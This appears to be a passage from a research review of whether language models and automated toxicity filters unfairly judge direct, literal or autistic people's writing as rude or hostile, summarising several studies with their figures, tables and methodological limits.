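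A hypothetical example shows how weak a panel's judgement of hostility can be as evidence of what a writer meant. Suppose 5 per cent of both tactful and blunt messages are meant as attacks, and the panel recognises 80 per cent of the attacks in each group. Suppose it also mistakes 10 per cent of harmless tactful messages and 40 per cent of harmless blunt ones for hostile. When the panel calls a tactful message hostile, the chance that the writer meant it that way is about 30 per cent. For a blunt message, it is less than 10 per cent. The panel's verdict is much less reliable for blunt writers because it raises more false alarms about them.

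The studies so far don't provide the real figures. The envelope experiment is the clearest demonstration that observers misjudge autistic people, but it used video, and a version with written statements would be a more direct test. It does show that the problem goes beyond taste, because the viewers were wrong about a matter of fact. Many changed their minds after a brief mention of autism, although nothing the speaker had said or done was different. Their ratings therefore reflected their own assumptions as well as the speaker's honesty.

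Replacing the panel with autistic readers would not settle what a writer meant, because the evidence is mixed on whether autistic people read one another better. But if the two panels disagree, for instance over whether a language model was right to rate a direct reply as hostile, a team has reason to look for other evidence of intent, such as the writer's own account or the facts the message refers to.

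## Do language models rate direct and literal replies as poor communication?

In the most direct test so far, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o faulted about three quarters of the direct and literal replies that researchers showed it (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*). When they added two short sentences about autism and neurodiversity to the prompt, GPT-4o criticised almost none of the literal replies but still faulted more than half of the direct ones. However, GPT-4o had also written the dialogues, and no human readers judged them, so it is hard to say how much of the criticism was unfair.

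### Three hundred short dialogues

Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 two-message dialogues, 100 for each of three situations in which autistic and non-autistic people often misunderstand each other. In every dialogue, Speaker 1 makes a remark or asks a question and Speaker 2 gives a direct or literal reply. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers then reviewed and revised the dialogues.

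In the indirect requests, Speaker 1 hints at a question without asking it directly. For example, Speaker 1 asks whether Speaker 2 checked if there are any tickets left, and Speaker 2 answers, "Yes, I checked." In the figurative dialogues, Speaker 2 takes an idiom literally. When Speaker 1 says somebody's words cut like a knife, Speaker 2 asks whether anyone is bleeding. In the bluntness dialogues, Speaker 2 says something direct that could seem rude. In one, Speaker 1 is thinking of taking up photography, and Speaker 2 replies, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up." In GPT-4o's original version, Speaker 2 called Speaker 1 bad at creative things. The revision replaced the insult with a fact about the past, but it is about as discouraging.

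The researchers then gave GPT-4o one dialogue at a time. They told it to act as "a communication expert" and asked whether Speaker 1, Speaker 2, both or neither needed to improve their communication. GPT-4o also had to explain its choice.

Each dialogue was run with four versions of this prompt, producing 1,200 verdicts. The basic version gave no context. The second added "One of the two speakers is autistic", without identifying which. The third added "Take a neurodiversity-informed stance", and the fourth included both sentences. The table shows how often GPT-4o's verdict was that only Speaker 2 needed to improve.

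| Added to the prompt | Indirect requests | Figurative speech | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both sentences | 12% | 1% | 53% |

The three figures in the top row are too close to rank, because each has a margin of error of about nine points. Nearly all the other verdicts were "neither". GPT-4o almost never blamed Speaker 1 or both speakers, even for the indirect requests, where one could easily argue that the question was unclear. It made that argument only twice with the basic prompt.

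Haroon and colleagues compared the prompts using the Stuart–Maxwell test, which checks whether the same items receive a different spread of verdicts under two conditions. With only two possible verdicts, the test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ is the number of items that changed in one direction and $c$ the number that changed in the other. For figurative speech, the statistic for the top and bottom rows was 75.0, which matches 75 verdicts moving away from Speaker 2 and none moving back, so the added sentences had a very consistent effect.

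The neurodiversity sentence lowered the figures more than the autism sentence did, although the difference was not statistically significant for indirect requests. Haroon and colleagues suggest that this reflects the texts GPT-4o learned from. Writing about "autism" is often clinical and focused on deficits, whereas people adopted the word "neurodiversity" to challenge that view. A simpler explanation is that the autism sentence states a fact about the speakers, while the neurodiversity sentence is an instruction about what attitude to take. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though a prompt that said "Take an autism-informed stance" would have helped.

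### Why bluntness moved least

With both sentences in the prompt, GPT-4o still criticised 66 of the 300 replies, 53 of them blunt. With the autism sentence alone, the figure for bluntness fell from 77 to 70 per cent, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons ($p$ = 0.118).

The main reason is probably that autism excuses a misunderstanding more easily than a hurtful remark. If Speaker 2 took an idiom literally, nobody is at fault, but "Don't get your hopes up" is just as discouraging from an autistic friend as from anyone else. GPT-4o's explanations often followed this reasoning. According to one, the mention of autism "doesn't change the need for Speaker 2 to communicate more considerately".

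The added sentences could also count against the blunt speaker. Because the prompt did not specify which speaker was autistic, GPT-4o sometimes treated Speaker 1 as autistic and wrote that an autistic person would find the comment especially discouraging. It also sometimes interpreted a neurodiversity-informed stance as a call for sensitivity and positive reinforcement, then marked Speaker 2 down for not providing them.

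GPT-4o's judgments also depended on what Speaker 2 was blunt about. It accepted a reply that turned down a beach trip because the speaker didn't enjoy sand or the ocean. It objected when Speaker 2 told someone who hoped to learn chess that the game was slow and complicated and that most people lose interest fast. The replies are equally plain, but the first declines a shared plan while the second discourages a personal hope. Haroon and colleagues noticed this pattern while reading the explanations and did not count how often it occurred. If the pattern is general, GPT-4o was reacting partly to what the blunt speakers said, and changing its view of autistic style would not remove its objection to the content.

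### From a literal reply to a bad motive

In some explanations given with the basic prompt, GPT-4o judged Speaker 2's intentions as well as the clarity of the reply. It described literal responses to figures of speech as "purposeful deflection" or as "choosing to ignore" the expression, and called some speakers dismissive or sarcastic. Calling a reply deflection casts doubt on the speaker's credibility, and calling a speaker sarcastic comes close to calling them hostile. An employer's software would harm an applicant more by recording an answer as evasive than by recording it as incomplete.

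GPT-4o also sometimes assumed that a literal reply was deliberate and approved of it. In one exchange, Speaker 1 said that a woman had a sharp tongue, and Speaker 2 asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o called this "witty" and said that neither speaker needed to improve. Whether it praised the reply as a joke or condemned it as a deflection, GPT-4o often missed the possibility that Speaker 2 hadn't understood the idiom. After the researchers added the autism sentence, GPT-4o was more likely to recognise a literal interpretation, but it still tended to call this Speaker 2's difficulty and did not suggest that Speaker 1 speak more plainly.

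It is unclear how common these accusations were, because Haroon and colleagues analysed at least a quarter of the explanations in each scenario and condition but quote examples without giving totals. The explanations also may not reveal why GPT-4o reached its verdicts. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasons need not match the factors that drive its answers. But an unfounded accusation of sarcasm can do harm if an employer or teacher reads it, whether or not it influenced the verdict.

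Chatbots seem inclined to settle on one interpretation when the evidence allows several. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings for no obvious reason. Only 9 of the 72 responses left the interpretation open, by a strict standard that also ruled out advice presupposing one interpretation. By a narrower count, 29 responses (40 per cent) gave a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. One researcher did all the coding, and the prompts asked for help with interpretation, which gave the models some reason to offer one. The tendency would still be risky in a model judging two lines of dialogue without information about the speakers.

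### How much of the criticism was unfair?

Haroon and colleagues did not pair their direct replies with tactful versions that had the same content, so the results can't show a penalty for style alone. After "Yes, I checked", Speaker 1 still doesn't know whether there are any tickets. GPT-4o may have objected to the missing information, in which case it would have disliked "Yes, I did check, thanks for asking!" just as much. The colleague who told the manager which sections of the report were done did supply the information, so these verdicts are a poor guide to how GPT-4o would judge that message.

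The study's design also partly explains the high figures in the top row. The researchers wanted examples of misunderstandings, and for the bluntness dialogues they wanted direct statements that might seem rude. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the dialogues, so a score of 77 per cent may mostly mean that it succeeded in writing replies it would classify as rude. Revisions by autistic people made the dialogues more realistic but not representative of what autistic people write, so the percentages don't measure how often GPT-4o would criticise a real autistic person's emails. The comparison between prompts is much more reliable because all four used the same dialogues.

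The direct speaker always spoke second, and GPT-4o might tend to blame whoever replies, perhaps because the reply is where a conversation visibly goes wrong. This could have inflated every figure in the table and might explain why Speaker 1 so rarely took the blame. But it can't explain why the figures fell so far when the prompt changed, because the order stayed the same, or why GPT-4o accepted the beach reply and rejected the chess one. Researchers could test for an order effect with dialogues in which the direct speaker goes first. This would work for bluntness but not for literal misunderstandings, which can only occur in a reply.

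Perhaps the biggest gap is the lack of human ratings. Without them, it is unclear whether GPT-4o shares a common reaction when it says that the person who asked about bleeding should improve, or is harsher than most people. Human ratings of autistic people's speech transcripts can't answer this, since they involved different material and different questions.

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison. It describes a training tool in which non-autistic people chat with a direct, literal AI character. The later study adapted its dialogue prompts from this tool, and both projects used the same version of GPT-4o. Three autistic advisers said the character's blunt tone matched their own experience of communicating, which had sometimes drawn negative reactions. But when 12 non-autistic people tried the tool, five said the messages meant to be blunt did not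 always seem that way, and described some as neutral, factual or reasonable.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o overestimates how rude people find directness. The participants read different messages from the ones in the 300 dialogues, and they knew they were there to learn about autistic communication, which probably made them more charitable. They were also all recruited from one university campus.

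Autistic readers might also dislike some of the replies. The advisers' task was to make the dialogues reflect autistic communication, and a reply can do that and still be unkind. Many autistic people would presumably be hurt to hear that their painting phase didn't last. Some of the 53 per cent of blunt replies that GPT-4o still criticised may deserve it, and a judge that excused them all would not necessarily be fairer. The literal replies are a stronger case for unfairness, because it is hard to justify calling an honest misunderstanding sarcastic.

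For the same reason, the fall from 76 to 1 per cent does not show that the longer prompt made GPT-4o more accurate. The dialogues included no replies meant as attacks, so a model that answered "neither" to everything would score 0 per cent in every cell of the table but be useless for detecting abuse. The results do show that GPT-4o's verdict on literal replies was not fixed and that its default depended heavily on what the prompt left out, though they leave open whether such wording is a good remedy.

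### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated this test on a model released in 2026. GPT-4o is now two generations old, and its scores may not hold for its successors. A few recent studies test how newer models judge directness, politeness or motive, but none included autistic writers.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers built a game in which people and language models play a human resources officer who must write difficult emails, such as one refusing a new employee's request for a private office. Language models acting as judges then compared emails written for the same scenario and picked the one that better achieved its goal. The researchers turned these choices into rankings. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5, along with weaker models such as GPT-4o.

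Nguyen and colleagues looked at emails that two judges had ranked at least 20 places apart. In three of the five scenarios, the weaker models ranked the more direct emails higher, while the stronger models favored the more tactful ones. If that is a general trend, replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model as the judge could lower the rankings of direct emails.

But the study used "tact" in an unusual sense. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each email on whether it handled the situation without saying too much, using a definition written for each scenario. In the office example, an email lost marks for offering noise-cancelling headphones as consolation, which many people would consider thoughtful. Weaker models favourably rated emails that reminded the new employee of his higher salary, while stronger ones rated them unfavourably. Ordinary politeness did not separate weaker judges from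 stronger ones nearly as well. The study is better evidence that strong models penalise oversharing than that they penalise bluntness. A penalty for oversharing could still affect autistic people who write in great detail, but that would need a separate test.

An LLM judge can also treat blunt writers unequally without misreading them. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a judge that sorts remarks by how politely they are phrased. It agreed with the researchers on 91 per cent of 43 remarks, but on 70 per cent of another team's 135 pieces of feedback. The judge recognised all 31 remarks that were openly direct, but only 1 of 14 in which the speaker hinted at criticism.

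Much of the difference came from the reference standard. The people who labelled the second set knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a put-down when the speaker had rated the performance 0 out of 3, whereas the judge had only the words. By the same logic, software that looks for criticism would catch the blunt critic every time and usually miss the tactful one, even if both disliked the performance equally.

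In one study, current models judged motives generously, in contrast to GPT-4o's accusations of sarcasm. Wu and Shi tested four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemma 4 12B. The models read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that were never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, all five models rated his motives more generously than human participants had. The Claude models scored his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher on a six-point scale, and his wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

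GPT-4o rated the whistleblower just as favorably in Wu and Shi's earlier work, so newer models have not necessarily become less likely to assume bad motives. The scenario probably matters more than the model's age, because reporting fraud is admirable, while answering an idiom literally is merely odd. When the doctor kept quiet about the fraud, Gemma rated him lower than people did even on good motives such as duty.

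In a similar scenario about misleading financial advice, Wu and Shi let Gemma describe the whistleblower's motives in its own words. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's answers. When they added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. An unexpectedly literal or curt reply might also give Gemma a reason to infer malice, but nobody seems to have tested this.

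### How models portray autistic people

In the second phase of their study, Haroon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to invent autistic communication instead of judging it. They listed 50 sources of conflict between married partners, such as refusing to do agreed chores, and had GPT-4o write a conversation of up to six messages about each. In a separate request, they told it to choose one partner to be autistic, rewrite the conversation to reflect this and explain its decision.

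The autistic partners in the new versions often missed the emotional weight of a situation, struggled to express their feelings and preferred to deal with problems alone. Their spouses usually came across as flexible and emotionally aware. GPT-4o suggested that one partner had not said thank you because of an "innate difficulty in remembering to verbalize gratitude", and that another had broken a laptop because of overwhelming feelings. It also described autistic partners as logical, practical and focused on solutions, but often treated these strengths as a lack of emotional sensitivity.

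Haroon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o blamed the autistic partners for causing conflict, but their evidence is weak. Their first prompt required one partner to be "clearly at fault", and they do not report how often GPT-4o chose the autistic partner, which would happen about half the time by chance. The second prompt told GPT-4o to justify its choice by comparing the partners' communication styles, which was likely to elicit stereotypes. The stereotypes it used are still informative, since the prompt did not specify that an autistic person should be ungrateful or break things.

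Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. They ran 120 simulations in which GPT-4o-mini played four fictional students who had to finish a group assignment by 5 p.m. One student in each run was autistic, and each of the four had that role in 30 runs. Whenever two students finished a conversation, the researchers asked both how it had gone.

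Non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58 per cent of their conversations with an autistic partner, compared with 43 per cent with a non-autistic partner. They said 77 per cent of the time that they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism, typically by being more patient or offering help. The autistic students rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and were often grateful for it. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent on others' accommodation.

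The answers depended a lot on the question. When asked specifically about difficulties caused by their partner's autism, the non-autistic students reported them only 35 per cent of the time. Autistic students, asked about difficulties caused by their partner not being autistic, reported them 76 per cent of the time. One model produced all these answers, and conversations within a run could influence later ones, so the answers are not independent and the significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. Park and colleagues tested only this model and call for replications on newer ones.

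These simulations measure the model's reaction to the autism label. GPT-4o-mini was told which student was autistic, and the researchers analysed its answers to their questions without checking whether the autistic students had written differently. The result is closer to identity-term bias than to a penalty for communication style. It seems to conflict with the first phase of Haroon and colleagues' study, where mentioning autism made GPT-4o more lenient. The two findings are compatible if the label makes a model both more likely to predict problems and more lenient about them.

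Smaller open models may barely distinguish autistic writing from neurotypical writing. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, asked ten of them to rewrite sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording (a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1), and both versions preserved the meaning equally well. Most models gave nearly the same output for both. Some produced only a heading or an empty placeholder, so the scores partly reflect failures at the task and are weak evidence of a particular stereotype.

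The *NeuroBridge* team tried to avoid stereotypes by leaving autism out of their prompts and giving GPT-4o worked examples instead. With these instructions, the model often made the other speaker responsible for being clear, whereas in the 300 dialogues it had usually expected the literal speaker to guess what was meant. If a user asked, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?", GPT-4o explained that this could be read as a yes-or-no question and suggested asking for specific methods.

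By the end of the session, all 12 participants agreed that autism is a social difference that others need to understand, but some also came away with a lower opinion of autistic people's abilities. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because the character took common metaphors too literally. Two wondered whether the software was underestimating autistic people by treating a thumbs-up or fire emoji as hard to interpret. The autistic advisers, who had reviewed similar examples during development, pointed out that something that looks simple can still be confusing in some contexts.

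## Do automated filters mistake neurodivergent writing for hostility?

No published study seems to have tested whether hostility filters flag harmless messages in autistic people's ordinary writing. GPT-4o's tendency to label literal replies as sarcastic gives some reason to worry, but many of the filters that websites use are smaller models trained for a narrower job, so they may not make the same mistake. Researchers have mostly tested how filters score text containing the word "autistic" and insults aimed at disabled people. Older classifiers rated harmless sentences as more toxic when the sentences mentioned a disability, and many filters gave low toxicity scores to comments that disabled people found very offensive.

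### Changing one word

*Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) introduced a test called BITS, and *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) revised it. Five of the test's ten sentence templates are neutral, such as "I am a ___ student", and the other five contain an emotional word, such as "My ___ friend made me feel ecstatic". The researchers filled the blank with terms from four groups: everyday disability terms ("autistic", "deaf", "blind" and two outdated phrases with "handicapped"), clinical terms such as "autism spectrum disorder", terms for non-disabled people such as "neurotypical", and ordinary adjectives.

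They then compared each sentence with a version that had no group term. If $f(x)$ is the score without the term and $f(x_g)$ the score with it, the average effect over $n$ sentences is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[f(x_g)-f(x)\right]$$

In the 2023 study, Venkit and colleagues tested two versions of Toxic-BERT, a free toxicity classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. Everyday disability terms raised the score by 0.06 in the original version and by 0.10 in the one meant to be less biased. Terms for non-disabled people raised it by only 0.01.

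These averages combine five disability terms, but Venkit and Wilson report that "autistic" and "mentally handicapped" received much higher toxicity scores than the others. If those two terms accounted for the whole 0.10 average increase, each would have added about 0.25, enough to get many harmless sentences flagged.

Clinical terms raised Toxic-BERT's scores by only 0.01. The classifier therefore scored the more natural wording, which many autistic people prefer, as more toxic. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 87 per cent of autistic American adults preferred phrases like "autistic person" to "person with autism".

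Sentiment tools disagreed about which terms were negative. TextBlob lowered its scores for "autistic" but not "autism". VADER instead penalised clinical terms more than everyday ones, lowering its scores by 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. "Attention deficit disorder" and "depression" were among its lowest-scoring terms. VADER relies on a word list, so its low scores probably came from words like "disorder", wherever they appeared. In the 2021 test, its average score for clinical terms was −0.31 in four of the five neutral sentence templates. The average was higher in the fifth, presumably because that sentence contained the word "friend".

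Venkit and colleagues also swapped the terms into real sentences from Twitter and Reddit. The supposedly less biased version of Toxic-BERT gave these sentences an average toxicity of 0.25 with everyday disability terms and 0.06 with terms for non-disabled people. The original version's averages were 0.48 and 0.08. The 0.48 may be too high, because the 2021 paper gives 0.30 for tweets and 0.22 for Reddit comments with the disability terms.

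This probably happens because classifiers learn from data in which these words often appear in abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a widely used hate speech dataset, 85 per cent of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on such data makes fewer training errors if it treats the word itself as a sign of hate.

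Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, looked for the same problem at an earlier stage. They tested 11 encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. A common way to measure bias in an encoder is to compare a word $w$ with a set of pleasant words $A$ and a set of unpleasant words $B$:

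$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two lists are, and a negative result means the word is closer to the unpleasant set. Brandsen and colleagues used this kind of test and found generally high levels of bias against terms for autism, ADHD and other conditions. Words related to autism had a negative average association with words related to honesty, although many people consider honesty a common strength of autistic people. In a separate test on whole sentences, "I have autism" had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

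That comparison may be less serious than it sounds, because one of the negative concepts was disease, and an encoder could place autism near disease simply because medical texts discuss both. But medical language can't fully explain the bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, reports that it was particularly strong in tests involving slurs, violence and obsessiveness. An encoder also doesn't flag anything by itself, and a filter built on one might not inherit its associations.

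### Commercial filters and newer models

Most of these results are now mainly of historical interest, because VADER and TextBlob are simple tools and the encoders Brandsen and colleagues tested were small models such as GPT-2. Nobody seems to have repeated the BITS test on a language model released in 2026. *AccessEval* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about disability, but it measured the quality of their answers and did not ask them to score writing for toxicity.

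In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as Perspective, a free service from a Google subsidiary. Their word-swap test showed that commercial products were still biased by identity terms. Replacing a majority term with "gay", for instance, raised hate scores by an average of 0.24. They could not draw a conclusion about disability because one of their two datasets had no disability terms and the other had very few.

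A second test gave a clearer result for disability. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless and measured how often each service scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In a sample where half the sentences concerned disabled people, OpenAI's service scored 93 per cent and Google's 41 per cent. Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99 per cent of the harmless sentences about some groups. Many of the sentences were machine-written, so the exact figures may not apply to real comments, but the choice of service clearly made a large difference.

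### Insults in friendly words

Filters can also be too lenient. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments, which demean or discriminate against disabled people, and 25 others for comparison. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the toxicity of up to ten comments each, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also collected scores from three toxicity classifiers and four language models. The table shows the averages.

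| Who or what rated the comments | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (classifier) | 3.34 | 1.90 |
| Azure (classifier) | 3.39 | 1.34 |
| OpenAI (classifier) | 4.03 | 2.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 |

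The classifiers scored the ableist comments three to four points lower than the disabled raters did. The language models' scores were much closer to the raters' scores, and Llama's did not differ significantly from them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, though, because a classifier's score usually estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, while the raters judged how toxic it was. A comment that 40 per cent of readers would consider toxic is not necessarily a 4 out of 10 for severity. A fairer test compares how the classifiers and the raters ranked the comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the order and 0 is none, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.57 against the disabled raters, Azure 0.56 and Perspective 0.36. The language models scored between 0.36 and 0.51. Phutane and colleagues may have calculated the two sets of figures on slightly different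 comments, but the classifiers do not look clearly worse than the language models. A website that used one of the classifiers with a lower threshold might catch many more of these insults.

Most of the language models' errors involved comments that sounded friendly. On openly hostile comments, their scores did not differ significantly from those of disabled raters. But the patronising compliment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart", which contains nothing that looks like abuse, got an average of 9.67 from disabled raters and 3.80 from GPT-4.

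The results also depend on whose ratings count as correct. GPT-4 and Claude were too lenient by the disabled raters' standard but slightly too strict by that of the non-disabled raters. A team that used only a non-disabled panel as its reference standard would not have noticed that the models were underrating these insults.

Some of the 25 other comments described personal experiences, such as being unable to wear a mask because of a heart condition, so they give some idea of how newer models treat harmless mentions of disability. The language models' toxicity scores for the 25 comments did not differ significantly from the disabled raters' scores. This is mildly encouraging, but 25 comments are too few to rule out a bias against a particular word such as "autistic".

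### Autistic people discussing autism

AUTALIC, a dataset by Rizvi and colleagues, tests whether models can recognise prejudice against autistic people in context. It contains 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, most with the sentences immediately before and after. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, received training on the history of prejudice against autistic people. Three volunteers labelled each sentence, and 242 sentences, about 10 per cent, were judged ableist by majority vote. The volunteers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

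The researchers then gave the sentences, with the same context, to four small language models: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged sentences that are really ableist) with recall $R$ (the share of ableist sentences that the model flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

DeepSeek had the highest F1 scores, at 0.55 to 0.59 depending on the prompt, and Llama had the lowest, at 0.09 to 0.15. Labeling every sentence ableist would have beaten Llama, with an F1 of about 0.18 (precision of 0.10 and recall of 1).

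To find the cause of the errors, Rizvi and colleagues examined sentences that the volunteers classified unanimously but the models classified differently. Llama flagged 42 sentences that none of the volunteers considered ableist. Of these, 29 came from discussions within the autistic community, and 34 contained negative words such as "burden" or "harm".

In one example, a writer says that Autism Speaks, an American charity, has done enormous harm and that its perspective is that "autistic people are broken and that being autistic is horrible". The writer then adds, "Being autistic is not horrible." The volunteers and the models had to judge the sentence about the charity's perspective. The models called it ableist, as a reader probably would if they noticed only the words "broken" and "horrible" next to autistic people. But the sentence attributes this view to the charity, and the next sentence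 rejects it. All the volunteers who labelled it said it was not ableist. A forum that used one of these models to remove ableist comments would have removed a defence of autistic people.

The figure of 29 out of 42 would mean more if Rizvi and colleagues had compared it with the share of community discussion in the whole dataset. Several of the forums that contributed the most sentences were for autistic people. If most of the harmless sentences were also community discussion, Llama wasn't flagging it disproportionately. Many of the errors would still affect autistic people, because they are the ones having these conversations.

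In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how small models make these decisions. They asked versions of the same four models to classify 2,121 AUTALIC sentences and explain each answer in under five words. Two autistic graduate students checked a sample of the labels, and the researchers kept 283 on which both agreed. The models often relied on individual words. They frequently flagged "aspie", a dated and disputed nickname from Asperger's syndrome, even when autistic people used it to describe themselves. But they accepted sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even after the researchers had given them 58 examples of such language labelled as ableist.

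Whether a word like "deficit" is ableist depends partly on one's view of autism. The volunteers had been taught criticisms of the medical view, so the models were not clearly wrong when they labelled such words differently. Flagging someone for the term they use for themselves is much harder to justify.

*Beyond Keywords* also includes a sentence that the models handled better. It compares conversation with neurotypical people to a chess match in which one of the colours is invisible. Gemma labelled it "Figurative language, not harmful", while Llama and Mistral detected nothing in it directed at autistic people. DeepSeek produced the strange explanation that the sentence "normalizes autism by comparing it to invisibility". The unusual comparison therefore did not lead every model to find prejudice.

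All four models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading models, and the researchers warn that future models may perform differently. The models were also used to detect prejudice against autistic people, which is not the same as hostility. A filter could wrongly label a sentence ableist without rating it as rude or threatening.

### Why these errors do not reveal a style penalty

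A filter could make all of these mistakes and still treat blunt and tactful writers equally. BITS deliberately keeps the manner of writing constant, so "I am an autistic student" is no blunter than "I am a tall student". In AUTALIC, the models reacted to words like "broken", which even a tactful writer might use to describe a view they reject.

The collection by Phutane and colleagues includes a comment, typed mostly in capitals, that objected to a slur for people with dwarfism. Disabled raters scored its ableism at an average of 1.33 out of 10, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. The capitals could have raised the models' scores, but the comment also spelled out the slur, which seems a more likely explanation. Running the comment again in lower case, and then without the slur, would help to separate the effect of the capitals from that of the slur.

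The same study includes writing that would better test how filters handle emphasis. Participants wrote more than 800 explanations of why comments were or were not ableist, and disabled people often used capitals, repeated question marks and direct challenges. One wrote, "Who are YOU to say that it's possible or not?" More than a quarter of the project's disabled participants were autistic. A toxicity classifier might well flag some of these explanations, but Phutane and colleagues did not test this. Not every flag would be a mistake, because some of the writers were probably angry.

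Automated filters may penalise neurodivergent writing for its style. Toxicity classifiers have wrongly flagged African American English, which shows that they can penalise a way of writing as well as particular words. They also seem to depend heavily on obvious signs of abuse. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences in a dataset of mostly implied hate, but only 21 per cent in a dataset of openly abusive comments. If harmless blunt messages look more like open abuse than tactful ones do, such a filter would flag them more often. That resemblance needs testing, and most of the direct messages that autistic people describe writing contain no insults or swearing.

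### What happens to neurodivergent people's posts

The claim that filters mistake neurodivergent people's style for hostility is untested. The closest study of neurodivergent writers is probably by Chen and colleagues. They found that their emotion classifier labelled tweets by people with ADHD as annoyed more often, but they did not check whether the writers were annoyed.

Researchers could begin by adapting a study of another minority. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023) describes running a toxicity model on tweets by people who did and did not list non-binary pronouns. The model gave scores above 0.9 to a larger share of the non-binary users' tweets, even though the other users swore more. Swearing alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the non-binary users may have written more about gender or argued more with people who insulted them. A similar study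 of autistic users would have the same weakness unless people also read the flagged tweets and judged whether they were hostile.

The data for such a study already exist. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) analysed about 1 million tweets by 622 people who reported an ADHD diagnosis and 273,000 by 170 who reported an autism diagnosis. The researchers looked for signs of depression, but anyone with access to the tweets could run a toxicity classifier on them. Such data need careful handling. Chambers and Kelley describe two projects that trained models to predict from tweets whether the writer was autistic, and one of the teams later published a warning about potential harm.

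Evidence on how platforms treat neurodivergent people's posts is also scarce. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 British TikTok users, 73 of whom were disabled. After the researchers accounted for gender, sexuality and, where relevant, ethnicity, disabled users had about 2.3 times the odds of other users of reporting that they had had content removed, and about 2.7 times the odds of reporting that they believed TikTok had hidden their content without removing it. Disabled users also posted more on controversial topics, but among people who had posted on such topics, they still reported more removals.

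These are people's own accounts, and users can only guess whether a video had few viewers because TikTok hid it or because it wasn't popular. Some respondents described themselves as neurodivergent in a free-text answer, but Ungless and colleagues did not analyse them separately. TikTok posts are mainly videos, so a person's face, voice and subject could all affect how a post is treated. Ungless and colleagues cite leaked documents showing that TikTok's human moderators had deliberately limited the reach of videos featuring disabled people, regardless of what those people said or how they said it.

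## Do automated judges treat neurodivergent writers as less credible?

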